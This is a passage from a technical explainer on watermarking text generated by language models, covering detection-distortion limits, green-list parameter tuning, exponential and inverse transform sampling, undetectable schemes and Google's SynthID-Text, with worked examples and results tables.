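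Suppose a text consists of seven independent choices between two equally good words, and let α = 0.01. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible texts, each with probability 1/128, or about 0.0078. Because none of these probabilities exceeds α, the detector can catch every marked text even with ε = 0. One such scheme uses a random key to select one of the 128 texts with equal probability. The model writes that text, and the detector flags only that text. An unrelated text triggers a false alarm with probability at most 1/128, and over all keys each text still comes up equally often.

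With six fair choices there are only 64 texts, each with a probability of about 0.0156. At α = 0.01, the detector must miss at least 64 × (0.0156 − 0.01), or 36%, of watermarked texts. Shifting probability among the 64 texts cannot lower this miss rate, because each text is already above α and none can absorb another's excess. To lower it, the producer would have to allow texts that the model never writes.

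Watermarks are much harder to detect in predictable text. Suppose each of the seven choices is 99% certain. The most likely text then has a probability of 0.99⁷, or 0.932, and every other text has less than 0.01. When ε = 0, the detector must miss at least 0.932 − 0.01, or about 92% of marked texts. The other texts can take on much more probability while staying below α, so each percentage point of allowed distortion lowers this minimum by one point. With ε = 0.10 it falls to about 82%. Reducing it to 10% would take a distortion of 0.82, and the marked model would then seldom write the text it originally wrote 93% of the time.

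Longer text also lowers the miss rate, though slowly. With 100 choices that are each 99% certain, the lowest miss rate possible without distortion is about 36%, and with 200 it is about 12%. It reaches zero at 459 choices, when even the most likely text has a probability below 1%.

### Why the two limits agree

With the seven fair choices, the detector misses nothing, and the distortion is zero when the output distribution is averaged over keys. Under any one key, however, the model writes the same text every time, so its KL divergence from the unmarked model is ln 128, or 4.85 nats. This is exactly the minimum that the formula of He, Xu and colleagues requires for a fixed key with a false-positive rate of 1/128 and no misses.

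Exponential minimum sampling and inverse transform sampling, two well-known text schemes, preserve the distribution on average. Cai and colleagues show that under a single key, however, their average divergence equals the entropy of each choice, as in the earlier choice between "overcast" and "grey".

When a watermark preserves the text distribution on average over keys, its divergence under one key, averaged over keys, measures how much information the key gives about the text. This divergence cannot exceed the entropy of the text. A power of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1% requires 3.82 nats, or about 5.5 bits, so a text with less entropy cannot reach it unless the watermark also distorts the distribution averaged over keys. Seven binary choices have 7 bits of entropy if they are fair, but less than 0.6 if each is 99% certain.

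The same mistake is easy to make with the bank table. The owner's mark had about 80% power at a false-positive rate of 1%, which requires a KL divergence of at least 3.2 nats under one key. The divergence calculated for the thousand-row table was only 2.7 nats because the calculation used the overall share of rows in each category, where the keyed values of different customers average out. Someone who knows the key can look at each customer separately. A mortgage holder whose keyed value is "yes" has insurance with probability 0.82, and one whose keyed value is "no" has it with probability 0.72, while the unmarked probability is 0.80 for both. Calculated customer by customer, the divergence is about 9.8 nats, well above the minimum.

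### From the limit to a working scheme

The averaged limit comes from *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which treats watermarking as a hypothesis test where the set of texts to flag is random and linked to the output, as it is when a key picks one of 128 texts. Its formula for the minimum is the same whenever there are at least 1/α possible texts, which guarantees enough room below α. An earlier conference version of *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 result as optimal for one specific detector and proves that no other detector can do better. He, Liu and colleagues have since shown that the minimum stays the same whether the distribution of the shared random value is fixed in advance or tailored to the model, although some fixed choices cannot reach it.

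No deployed system meets the conditions for reaching the minimum distortion. The producer has to know the probability of every possible text and design the watermark for whole texts at once. The theory also sets no limit on how much randomness the producer and the detector share. A producer with less information or less randomness can't do better, so the minimum is still a valid lower bound, but it is a poor forecast of what a real watermark will achieve.

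The cap on false alarms is a strict assumption because it has to protect even a person who always writes the model's most likely sentence, and the derivation depends on this case. An owner who needed a low false-alarm rate only on average over ordinary human writing could sometimes do better than the limit. But this would mean accusing people who happened to write the predictable sentence, and for short factual answers there would be many of them.

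In the optimal scheme of Huang and colleagues, the detector needs the model and the prompt to work out which texts to flag, but a detector that receives only a text usually has neither. If it must work for every model without them, the rate of unavoidable misses can rise by up to 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, when α is small. This worst case involves fairly predictable text. Huang and colleagues bound the increase by roughly (1 − α)^(1/κ), where κ is the highest probability the model gives to any one text. With α = 0.01, the bound is about 28 percentage points for a text with seven fair binary choices, but less than 0.01 points for one with ten.

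He and colleagues avoid this loss by tailoring the shared random value to the model instead of the detector. Suppose a detector flags a text only when it equals a keyed string, drawn evenly from all strings of seven tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens there are 10²⁸ such strings, so the string would almost never match one of the 128 texts the model writes, and a distortion-free mark would nearly always go undetected. Drawing the string from the model's own distribution solves the problem in theory. He, Xu and colleagues object that a real system computes the shared value from a fixed key, which makes it deterministic, and that the theory leaves out the resulting loss of fidelity. That loss is the distortion under one key, so the objection doesn't undermine the lower bound on misses, which concerns the average over keys.

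The largest obstacle is computational, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can list them all and assign each its share of the keys. Producers have to apply the idea token by token instead. Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* that nobody has shown this approach to be optimal for whole texts, even when the rule for each token is optimal.

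How much this costs depends on how predictable the text is. For independent tokens with a low entropy of h nats each, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of tokens needed grows like ln(1/h)/h, while the guarantees for earlier schemes grew like 1/h². At h = 0.01 that is 460 against 10,000, before constant factors that may differ between the two. They also compared schemes on text from Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model, at a false-positive rate of 2%. These are the average numbers of tokens needed for detection at two settings of the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are:

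| Scheme | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' scheme | 15 | 60.5 |
| Green list | 136 | 63 |
| Exponential sampling | 93 | 890 |
| Inverse transform sampling | 222 | Over half of texts undetected |

The comparison favours the first row, because its detector had access to the model and the prompt and did not have to withstand editing. The other schemes work without that access and tolerate some changes to the text. The last column still illustrates the theory well. On predictable text, the green list did almost as well as the near-optimal scheme because it distorts the distribution, while the two older schemes that preserve the average had little entropy to use. At temperature 0 the model always writes the same text, so no scheme that preserves the average can work. In that case, even the best possible scheme with a distortion of ε would miss a share 1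 − α − ε of watermarked texts.

Schemes that do distort the distribution can also distort it more than necessary. Cai and colleagues tested a weak green-list mark on a newer model, Llama-3-8B. The mark distorted the output by about 0.05 nats per token, and the detector found 27% of marked web texts at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Those error rates require a total distortion of at least 1.9 nats, which the mark reached after about 40 tokens. On any longer text, it distorted the output more than an ideal design would have needed to.

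### The cost of carrying a message

Some watermarks also carry a message, such as the number of the buyer who received a copy. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, prove that with m equally likely messages the averaged limit keeps its form, but α/m replaces α and β also includes reading the wrong message. They assume that neither the text nor the shared random value reveals the message on its own. α is divided by m because an unmarked text can trigger a false alarm for any of the m messages, and the combined false-alarm rate must stay within α. With eight messages and α = 0.01, the limit for each message is 0.00125. Seven fair choices, which were enough for perfect detection without a message, now leave at least 84% of marked texts undetected or misread. Ten fair choices bring the minimum back to zero, so a three-bit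 message needs three more fair choices. An owner who wants to tell a thousand buyers apart therefore needs about ten more bits of entropy than plain detection does, or must accept more distortion. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Information Embedding*, had already shown that in long texts of independent tokens, a watermark that preserves the distribution cannot reliably carry more bits per token than the token's entropy. Reaching the limit for short texts proved harder. Huang, Tian and Narayanan found that an earlier construction by He's group does not work in general, and gave two that do.

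## Setting the strength of a watermark that favours chosen words

A green-list watermark changes the model's probabilities, and the provider sets the size of the change with two numbers. γ is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours at each step, and δ is the amount that the software adds to the raw scores of the favoured tokens.

### How the green list works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) starts with a strict version. The key splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model may write only green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the lists writes a red token about half the time, so just 16 green tokens in a row give a z-score of 4. But some words have only one sensible successor. For example, the token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", and half of all keys would forbid it.

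The softer version, which became the standard one, goes through these steps for each token:

1. The model computes its raw score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The software hashes the previous token with the key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds δ to the score of every green token and converts the scores into probabilities as usual.
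5. It draws the next token from these probabilities.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. In the earlier choice between "overcast" at 0.6 and "grey" at 0.4, the probability of "grey" rises to 0.83 if it is the only green word, and the probability of "overcast" rises to 0.92 if it is the only green word. If both words have the same colour, their probabilities stay the same relative to each other. A word with a probability close to 1 is still likely to be chosen when it is on the red list. Suppose "Obama" is red and has a probability of 0.99, and half of the remaining 0.01 belongs to green tokens. The model still writes "Obama" 96% of the time.

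The detector recomputes the green lists and counts green tokens, much as the owner of the bank table counted matches. With g green tokens among n, the z-score is

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

In one example from the paper, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, a watermarked passage of 36 tokens contained 28 green ones, compared with the 9 expected by chance, which gives a z-score above 7.

Repeated phrases can inflate this count because a keyed hash gives the same output for the same input, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of tokens only once.

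### Predicting detection and distortion

Providers have mostly chosen γ and δ by trial and error. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, derive formulas that predict the result. The first gives the share of green tokens in marked text:

γ′ = γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)).

The second gives the distortion per token under the key in use, as KL divergence in nats:

KL = δγ′ − ln(1 + γ(e^δ − 1)).

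This is the divergence between two biased coins, one that lands green with probability γ′ and one with probability γ. No other terms appear because the mark leaves the relative probabilities within each list unchanged. The third formula gives the detection power for a text of n tokens:

power ≈ Φ( [√n (γ′ − γ) − z₀√(γ(1 − γ))] / √(cγ′(1 − γ′)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z₀ is the z-score at which the detector flags a text (1.645 for a false-positive rate of 5%), and c corrects for dependence between tokens. With γ = 0.5, a 5% false-positive rate and independent tokens, so that c = 1, the formulas give these values:

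| δ | Green share γ′ | KL per token | Power at 50 tokens | Power at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.008 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Halving δ from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the distortion per token to a quarter, but the text must be four times as long for about the same power. For weak marks, power depends almost entirely on the total distortion of the text. The total required is roughly half the square of the sum of z₀ and the z-score for the desired power. A power of 97% at a 5% false-positive rate requires about 6.2 nats, a little over twice the theoretical minimum of 2.8.

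By the same approximation, a stricter test with 90% power at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 12.5 nats in total. At γ = 0.5, this means a δ of about 10/√n for a text of n tokens, or about 0.7 for 200 tokens and 0.3 for 1,000.

Dependence between tokens lowers these figures. Texts that stay on one topic repeat similar choices, so the green count varies more between texts than it would if the tokens were independent. To estimate c, a provider generates many texts with the same settings and divides the observed variance of the green count by nγ′(1 − γ′). Wang and colleagues found the largest values of c for Wikipedia articles, followed by long answers to questions and then general web text. If c were 2, the power of 0.97 in the table would fall to 0.91.

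### Choosing γ and δ together

Suppose a provider will accept a distortion of 0.1 nats per token. For any given γ, KL increases with δ, so only one δ gives exactly this distortion. Wang and colleagues therefore search over γ alone. For each candidate, they solve for δ, compute the power, and keep the pair with the highest power. The provider does this once, before generating anything, and applies the same pair to every token. For long texts, it makes more sense to fix the desired power and search for the smallest distortion that achieves it.

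With 50 tokens and a 5% false-positive rate, a budget of 0.1 nats gives these results:

| γ | δ | Green share γ′ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.999 | above 0.99 |

The last pair nearly bans a random tenth of the vocabulary. It does best because the green count of unmarked text varies less when γ is far from one half, so a smaller rise can be detected. Wang and colleagues start their search just below γ = n/(n + z₀²), the largest value at which power can exceed one half, and work downwards. For 50 tokens and a 5% false-positive rate, that limit is 0.95.

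A stricter false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 lowers the limit to 0.78. With γ = 0.9, about 1 in 200 unmarked texts of 50 tokens are entirely green, so no text of that length could justify an accusation at 1 in 10,000. An accusation would require at least 88 tokens, compared with 14 at γ = 0.5.

Cai and colleagues instead choose the γ that gives the smallest KL for a given rise in the share of green tokens, which is about 0.43 for a rise of 0.2. The two methods disagree because a ten-point rise from 0.90 to 1.00 is much stronger evidence than a ten-point rise from 0.45 to 0.55. Power is the better target in principle, because the provider wants more green tokens only as a means of detection.

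Wang and colleagues tested their choices on three small models, GPT-2, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, using texts of 50 tokens and a 5% false-positive rate. At a given distortion, more texts were detected with their settings than with the alternatives. In one test on GPT-2, they replaced a tenth of each text with unmarked text and used a detector that leaves out the least green stretch. Their method detected at least 95% of texts at a distortion of 0.07 nats per token, while the best pair from a grid search needed 0.12 and Cai and colleagues' criterion needed 0.14. The grid stopped at γ = 0.9, so part of the advantage may come from searching a wider range.

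They found the same general pattern on Gemma-2 9B, which has nine billion parameters, so the result isn't confined to tiny models. The short texts and the lenient false-positive rate are a more serious limitation, because a large γ looks best under those conditions.

### Why real text leaves less room

Vocabulary size barely affects any of these formulas. The detector records only whether each token is green, so vocabulary size matters only if it changes the share of probability on green tokens. Wang and colleagues calculate this share by treating every possible set of next-token probabilities as equally likely. This assumption spreads the probability over much of the vocabulary, so a random half of the tokens holds very nearly half of the probability. With a vocabulary of only 500 tokens, the exact green share at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 is 0.8805, while the simplified formula gives 0.8808.

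Real models usually put most of the probability on a few tokens, which weakens the mark's average effect. When only "overcast" and "grey" are possible, they have the same colour under half of all keys, and the mark has no effect under those keys. At δ = 1, the average green share over all keys is therefore 0.61 instead of the predicted 0.73, and the average KL is 0.054 nats instead of 0.111.

Cai and colleagues measured the KL per token on web text from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Their values differ from the formula in both directions:

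| γ | δ | KL from the formula | KL measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.69 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

A weak watermark distorts the text less than the formula predicts because it has almost no effect on predictable words. If "Obama" is red and the green alternatives have a combined probability of 0.005, a δ of 1 raises their probability to 1.3%, with a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats. A δ of 10 raises the chance of a wrong word to 99%, with a KL divergence of 5.2 nats for that one token. The formula caps KL at −ln γ, or 0.69 nats at γ = 0.5, because it assumes that the model always gives green tokens a share γ of the probability.

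The same problem affects the pair selected by the search above, γ = 0.9 with δ = 4.8. A word with a probability of 0.99 lands on the red list one time in ten, and the model then writes something else more than half the time. Overall, the model would write a different word about 6% of the time, compared with 1% without the watermark. The average distortion for such words would be about 0.18 nats, nearly twice the limit. A provider whose texts contain many names, figures or lines of code should therefore be wary of combining a large γ with a large δ, regardless of the formula's prediction.

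Wang and colleagues report a close fit between predicted and measured values, with an R² of at least 0.98 for both the green share and KL. But they fitted a straight line through the origin and let its slope vary, so measurements at exactly half the predicted values would also have fitted perfectly. The tests, which used values of δ up to 2, therefore support the claim that measured values are proportional to predicted ones, but not that the two are equal. A provider can still use the prediction by measuring the ratio on its own model and correcting for it.

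Detection also requires more distortion when the text is predictable. A count of the chosen words gives every token equal weight, including those where the model had no choice. If the text leaves half as much room to favour the chosen words as the formula assumes, a weak mark needs about twice the δ for the same power, and the total distortion doubles.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues account for predictability with spike entropy. At γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, it is the sum of p / (1 + 0.76p) over the vocabulary, where p is a token's probability. It ranges from 0.57 when one token is certain to almost 1 when many are equally likely. They prove that the expected share of green tokens is at least γ′ (here 0.88) times the average spike entropy. If every token in the text is certain, this bound is 0.88 × 0.57 = 0.5, the share expected by chance.

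They checked the bound on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. For the average spike entropy of 0.807, the bound predicts an average of at least 142 green tokens per text. The actual average was about 160, while Wang and colleagues' formula gives 176. With a threshold of z = 4, the detector found 98.4% of the texts, and all the texts it missed were in the most predictable quarter.

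### The same δ throughout a text

Cai and colleagues let δ differ for every position and every word, and looked for the smallest average KL that raises the average probability of green tokens by at least a required amount, Δ. They proved that the best solution uses a single δ for the whole text, even if some tokens have more room for a watermark than others.

A constant δ already adapts to each token. If G is the probability that the unmarked model writes a green token, the mark raises it by

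G(1 − G)(e^δ − 1) / (1 − G + Ge^δ),

a formula given by Wouters (2023), in *Optimizing watermarks for large language models*. With δ = 2, the rise is 0.38 when G is one half, 0.03 when G is 0.005, and zero when G is 0 or 1.

Keeping δ constant across tokens minimises the total KL for a given total green probability. At any token, a slight increase in δ raises the KL by δ nats per unit of green probability gained. Suppose δ is 1 at one token and 3 at another. Shifting a small amount of green probability from the second token to the first keeps the total the same and lowers the KL by two nats per unit shifted. Such reductions remain possible until the two values of δ are equal.

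In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) derived the green-list rule from a more general problem. They maximised the detector's expected total score, with a penalty on KL under each key, and the solution was to add a constant to the green tokens' scores. In their experiments, too, no other scheme gave better detection for the same KL.

The answer depends on measuring distortion by KL divergence. Wouters instead minimises the rise in log-perplexity. According to Cai and colleagues, he finds that the best policy is to ban red tokens completely where the expected loss is below a threshold and to add no watermark elsewhere. The KL solution seems safer, since log-perplexity can improve while the text gets worse.

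A provider could also fix the distortion of each token instead of δ. *SIMPLEMARK* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a scheme that carries a message and favours one of the 53 most likely tokens at each step. It sets a limit on KL divergence or total variation distance and shifts as much probability to the favoured token as the limit allows. As with a green list, the scheme multiplies the favoured probability by one factor and all the others by another.

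Giving every token the same KL budget is less efficient than using a constant δ. Suppose a text has two tokens, and green tokens hold half the probability at the first position but only 0.005 at the second, where the right word is red. A budget of 0.05 nats per token raises the green probabilities by 0.19 in total, and the chance of a green, and therefore wrong, second word rises to 4%. A constant δ of 0.92 produces the same total KL divergence, but it raises the green probabilities by 0.22 and the chance of a wrong second word to only 1.2%. However, a fixed budget guarantees a limit on the distortion of every token, which matters most to a provider who wants to hide the watermark from outsiders.

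### Adjusting δ to the prompt

The best δ is constant within a text but differs between texts. Cai and colleagues contrast the questions "Where is the capital of U.K.?" and "What is your favorite color?". The first question leaves almost no choice of words in the answer, so it needs a much larger δ for the same rise in green tokens. If a provider uses one δ for all prompts, the detection rate and the distortion vary from prompt to prompt.

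Tests by Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, illustrate the difference on newer models. They generated 200 tokens per prompt with two green-list settings, one weaker and one stronger, and measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Model and task | Perplexity: unmarked, weaker, stronger | Detected: weaker, stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, news | 4.92, 5.51, 6.65 | 96%, 99.8% |
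| Qwen3-4B-Base, answers to questions | 2.67, 3.04, 3.69 | 71%, 99% |
| Llama2-7B, news | 6.55, 7.09, 8.14 | 89%, 99.6% |
| Llama2-7B, answers to questions | 7.86, 8.47, 9.61 | 95%, 100% |

On each model, the weaker watermark was harder to detect in the task with more predictable text, as measured by lower perplexity without a watermark. On Qwen3-4B-Base, that task was question answering, and the detector missed 29% of the watermarked texts. With the stronger setting, the detector found nearly all the watermarked texts, but perplexity rose by between 22% and 38% across the four cases.

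Cai and colleagues' solution is to adjust δ while the model writes. The provider chooses the target rise Δ and a starting value for δ, typically about ten times Δ. After each token, the software calculates how much the mark raised the green probability at that position and updates δ:

new δ = old δ + η(Δ − rise).

The step size η is usually between 0.1 and 1. Suppose the target Δ is 0.2, η is 0.5 and δ starts at 2. If green tokens hold half the probability at the first position, the watermark raises their share by 0.38. This exceeds the target, so δ falls to 1.91. If the next token is certain, the watermark raises the share by zero, and δ increases to 2.01. Over a long text, δ settles near the constant that would have been best for that prompt.

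The method is known as dual gradient ascent because δ is the dual variable attached to the target. Cai and colleagues proved that the excess of the average distortion over the optimum and the shortfall from the target rise both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the green probabilities at different positions are independent draws from one distribution. If these probabilities drift over the course of a text, the error bounds grow with the size of the drift.

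The researchers compared this adaptive scheme with fixed values of δ on Llama-3-8B. For web text, they found these detection rates at two false-positive rates:

| Setting | Detected at 1 in 10,000 | Detected at 1 in a million | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, γ = 0.1, δ = 1 | 8% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Fixed, γ = 0.5, δ = 1 | 27% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Fixed, γ = 0.7, δ = 1 | 17% | 3% | 0.04 |
| Fixed, γ = 0.1, δ = 5 | 100% | 99% | 1.2 |
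| Fixed, γ = 0.5, δ = 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |
| Fixed, γ = 0.7, δ = 5 | 99% | 97% | 0.35 |
| Fixed, γ = 0.1, δ = 10 | 99% | 99% | 1.4 |
| Fixed, γ = 0.5, δ = 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Fixed, γ = 0.7, δ = 10 | 98% | 93% | 0.57 |
| Adaptive, Δ = 0.2 | 92% | 91% | 0.28 |
| Adaptive, Δ = 0.3 | 99% | 98% | 0.34 |
| Adaptive, Δ = 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Adaptive, Δ = 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.1 |

The adaptive scheme offers a better trade-off than most of the fixed settings, but only slightly better than the best of them. With Δ = 0.3, it barely beats the fixed pair γ = 0.7 and δ = 5. Cai and colleagues count that pair as inefficient on this model because they judge it by the rise in green tokens. The pair does well on detection because its γ is high, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' power formula. The table also has no fixed setting between δ = 1 and δ = 5, although Cai and colleagues'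 own plots show that γ = 0.5 with δ = 2, a common choice, is close to optimal on Llama-3-8B, but not on the smaller OPT-2.7B.

The stronger argument for the adaptive scheme is that, for each target, the rise in green tokens stayed close to Δ across prompts and models, while a fixed δ produced widely scattered results. This consistency matters to providers that must detect nearly every text, because they care more about the worst prompts than the average. The adaptive scheme was only modestly slower in a small timing test, adding 9.7% to generation time compared with 5.8% for a fixed δ.

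This consistency distorts predictable texts more. If every token allowed as much choice as the formulas assume, a rise of 0.2 would add about 0.08 nats of distortion per token, but on Llama-3-8B it added 0.28. When a prompt leaves little choice, the software keeps raising δ until the model starts to choose different words. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort a correct answer or add unnecessary words.

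Repetition is an extreme case because when the model gets stuck in a loop, each next token is almost certain, so the mark has no effect and δ climbs rapidly. The researchers suggest using such a jump to flag repetitive text, and they capped δ at 15 in their tests. A provider who cares about accuracy would need a far lower cap and would have to accept that more watermarked texts would go undetected. With δ = 2, a red word that the model is 99% sure of still appears 96% of the time, but with δ = 15 it would almost never appear.

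## Marking text without changing its average distribution

A green-list watermark changes the model's probabilities. The other approach leaves them unchanged and uses a secret key to generate the random number that selects each word, so that anyone with the key can later check how well the words match the numbers.

### Exponential sampling with three words

Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal uses a rule with the name exponential minimum sampling. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2. The software goes through these steps:

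1. It hashes the last few tokens with the key to get a number u between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary.
2. It computes −ln(u) for each word and divides the result by the word's probability.
3. It writes the word with the smallest result.

| Word | Probability | Keyed number u | −ln(u) | Divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| grey | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
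| windy | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

The model writes "grey". "Windy" has a slightly higher keyed number, but the division favours words that the model considers more likely.

Averaged over keys, every word keeps its probability. With a random key, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln(u) exceeds t with probability e^(−t). After the division, the result for a word with probability p exceeds t with probability e^(−pt). Waiting times for random events follow the same formula, so the rule works like three alarm clocks with average ringing rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the first clock to ring decides the word. The probability density for "grey" ringing at time t, with the other two still silent, is

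0.3 e^(−0.3t) × e^(−0.5t) × e^(−0.2t) = 0.3 e^(−t).

Integrating this over t from 0 to infinity gives 0.3, the original probability. The exponents always add up to −t because the probabilities add up to 1, so the proof works for any word in a vocabulary of any size.

Many papers call this rule Gumbel sampling. Taking minus the logarithm of each result in step 3 turns the rule into adding noise to the logarithm of each probability and picking the largest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution.

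The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes u for each token and adds up −ln(1 − u), so "grey" contributes −ln(0.19), or 1.66. Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Marked text with these three probabilities averages 1.78, because tokens with high keyed numbers are chosen more often. After 50 such tokens the expected total is 89 instead of 50, a difference of about 5.5 standard deviations.

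In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) analysed a variant that adds up −ln(u) instead. They proved that marking lowers the expected score of a word with probability p by 1 − p. A word with probability 0.2 therefore contributes 0.8 to the evidence, while one with probability 0.99 contributes only 0.01.

### Inverse transform sampling and a list of random numbers

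Kuditipudi and colleagues also built a watermark on inverse transform sampling. The key supplies an order of the words and a single number between 0 and 1, and each word in turn gets a stretch of that interval as long as its probability. If the order is "windy", "overcast", "grey", with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, "windy" covers 0 to 0.2, "overcast" covers 0.2 to 0.7, and "grey" covers the rest. A keyed number of 0.81 falls in the last stretch, so the model writes "grey". A random number lands in each stretch with that word's probability, whatever the order.

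Without the model, the detector can't compute where the stretches begin and end, but it has the order. In marked text, high numbers tend to go with words late in the order. The detector adds up the differences between each keyed number and the word's relative position in the order, and a small total is evidence of the mark.

The researchers used a long list of random numbers, generated in advance, as the key instead of hashing earlier words. Each answer uses the entries from a random starting point onward. The detector tries the text at each position in the list, keeps the best fit, and computes a p-value by comparing it with the best fits to newly drawn random lists. Another version also allows for inserted or deleted words.

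With exponential sampling, this version was reliably detectable at a p-value of 0.01 from 35 tokens on OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, even after random edits to between 40% and 50% of the tokens. Inverse transform sampling needed two to three times as many tokens for similar p-values on unedited text. Its simplest detector was faster, taking 0.004 seconds on a laptop with a list of 10,000 entries, compared with 3.2 seconds for the edit-tolerant exponential version.

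### A mark that no efficient program can find

Christ and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, undetectability. A mark is undetectable if no program without the key can work out in polynomial time whether it is sending prompts to the original model or the marked one, no matter how many prompts it sends. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key.

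Any watermark that can be detected with its key changes the distribution of text under that key. An undetectable watermark does too, but finding the change without the key would take an infeasible amount of computing. Golowich and Moitra point out that an undetectable watermark may therefore slightly change the distribution of even a single answer, whereas exponential sampling preserves that distribution when averaged over keys. They still regard undetectability as the stronger guarantee for practical purposes, because it covers any number of answers and any efficient use of them. The watermark could then account for only a negligible part of any loss in quality.

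Christ and colleagues' scheme hashes a whole block of text to obtain the random numbers for the next block. It extends each block until the words in it are unpredictable enough that the same block will almost certainly never occur again, so the numbers don't repeat. However, changing one word in a block destroys the mark in the next. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated a block length of about ten tokens from ten 100-token answers by Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. Replacing roughly a tenth of the text could therefore remove the mark.

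Golowich and Moitra constructed an undetectable watermark that survives insertions, deletions and substitutions in a constant share of the text, if the text has enough entropy throughout. Their proof needs a vocabulary that grows with the security parameter. They suggest enlarging the vocabulary by treating groups of tokens as single symbols, but *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* lists the vocabulary requirement among the reasons no existing undetectable scheme is practical.

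### SynthID-Text and its live test

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. It draws candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each round, the key gives every token a new score of 0 or 1. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

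The number of candidates in each match determines whether the average distribution survives. Take a single match with "overcast" at 0.6 and "grey" at 0.4:

| Keyed scores | Probability of "overcast" with two candidates | With three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for both words (half of keys) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only "overcast" scores 1 (a quarter of keys) | 0.84 | 0.936 |
| Only "grey" scores 1 (a quarter of keys) | 0.36 | 0.216 |
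| Average over keys | 0.60 | 0.588 |

With two candidates, "grey" wins under the third row's keys unless both candidates are "overcast", which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36. Averaged over keys, the probability of "overcast" is exactly 0.60. A third candidate strengthens the key's influence but lowers that average to 0.588. Dathathri and colleagues call the two-candidate setting non-distortionary and settings with more candidates distortionary.

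Most of the experiments used 30 rounds. The detector averages the words' keyed scores over all rounds, which gives about 0.5 for unmarked text and a higher average for marked text. Each round uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less evidence.

For the live test, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a model with the two-candidate watermark and an equal number to the same model without it, then compared user ratings across about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the share of thumbs-down ratings 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers from the open-weight model Gemma 7B-IT to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark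 slowed generation on that model by 0.57%.

The live test is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make individual answers noticeably worse. Users rated one response at a time, so the test could not show whether repeated answers to the same prompt became more alike. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their setting reduces variety among such answers.

The two-candidate setting's watermark was easier to detect than exponential sampling's at equal text lengths, most clearly at low temperatures, where text is more predictable. The distortionary setting's watermark was detected in substantially more 200-token texts than a green list's for the same rise in log-perplexity.

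Google released the tool's code in October 2024. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind told Axios (*Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024) that a sophisticated method is no use if it can't run at the scale of today's AI systems. Nemecek and colleagues have since tested the public version and found a less favourable detection rate.

### The dispute over the name "distortion-free"

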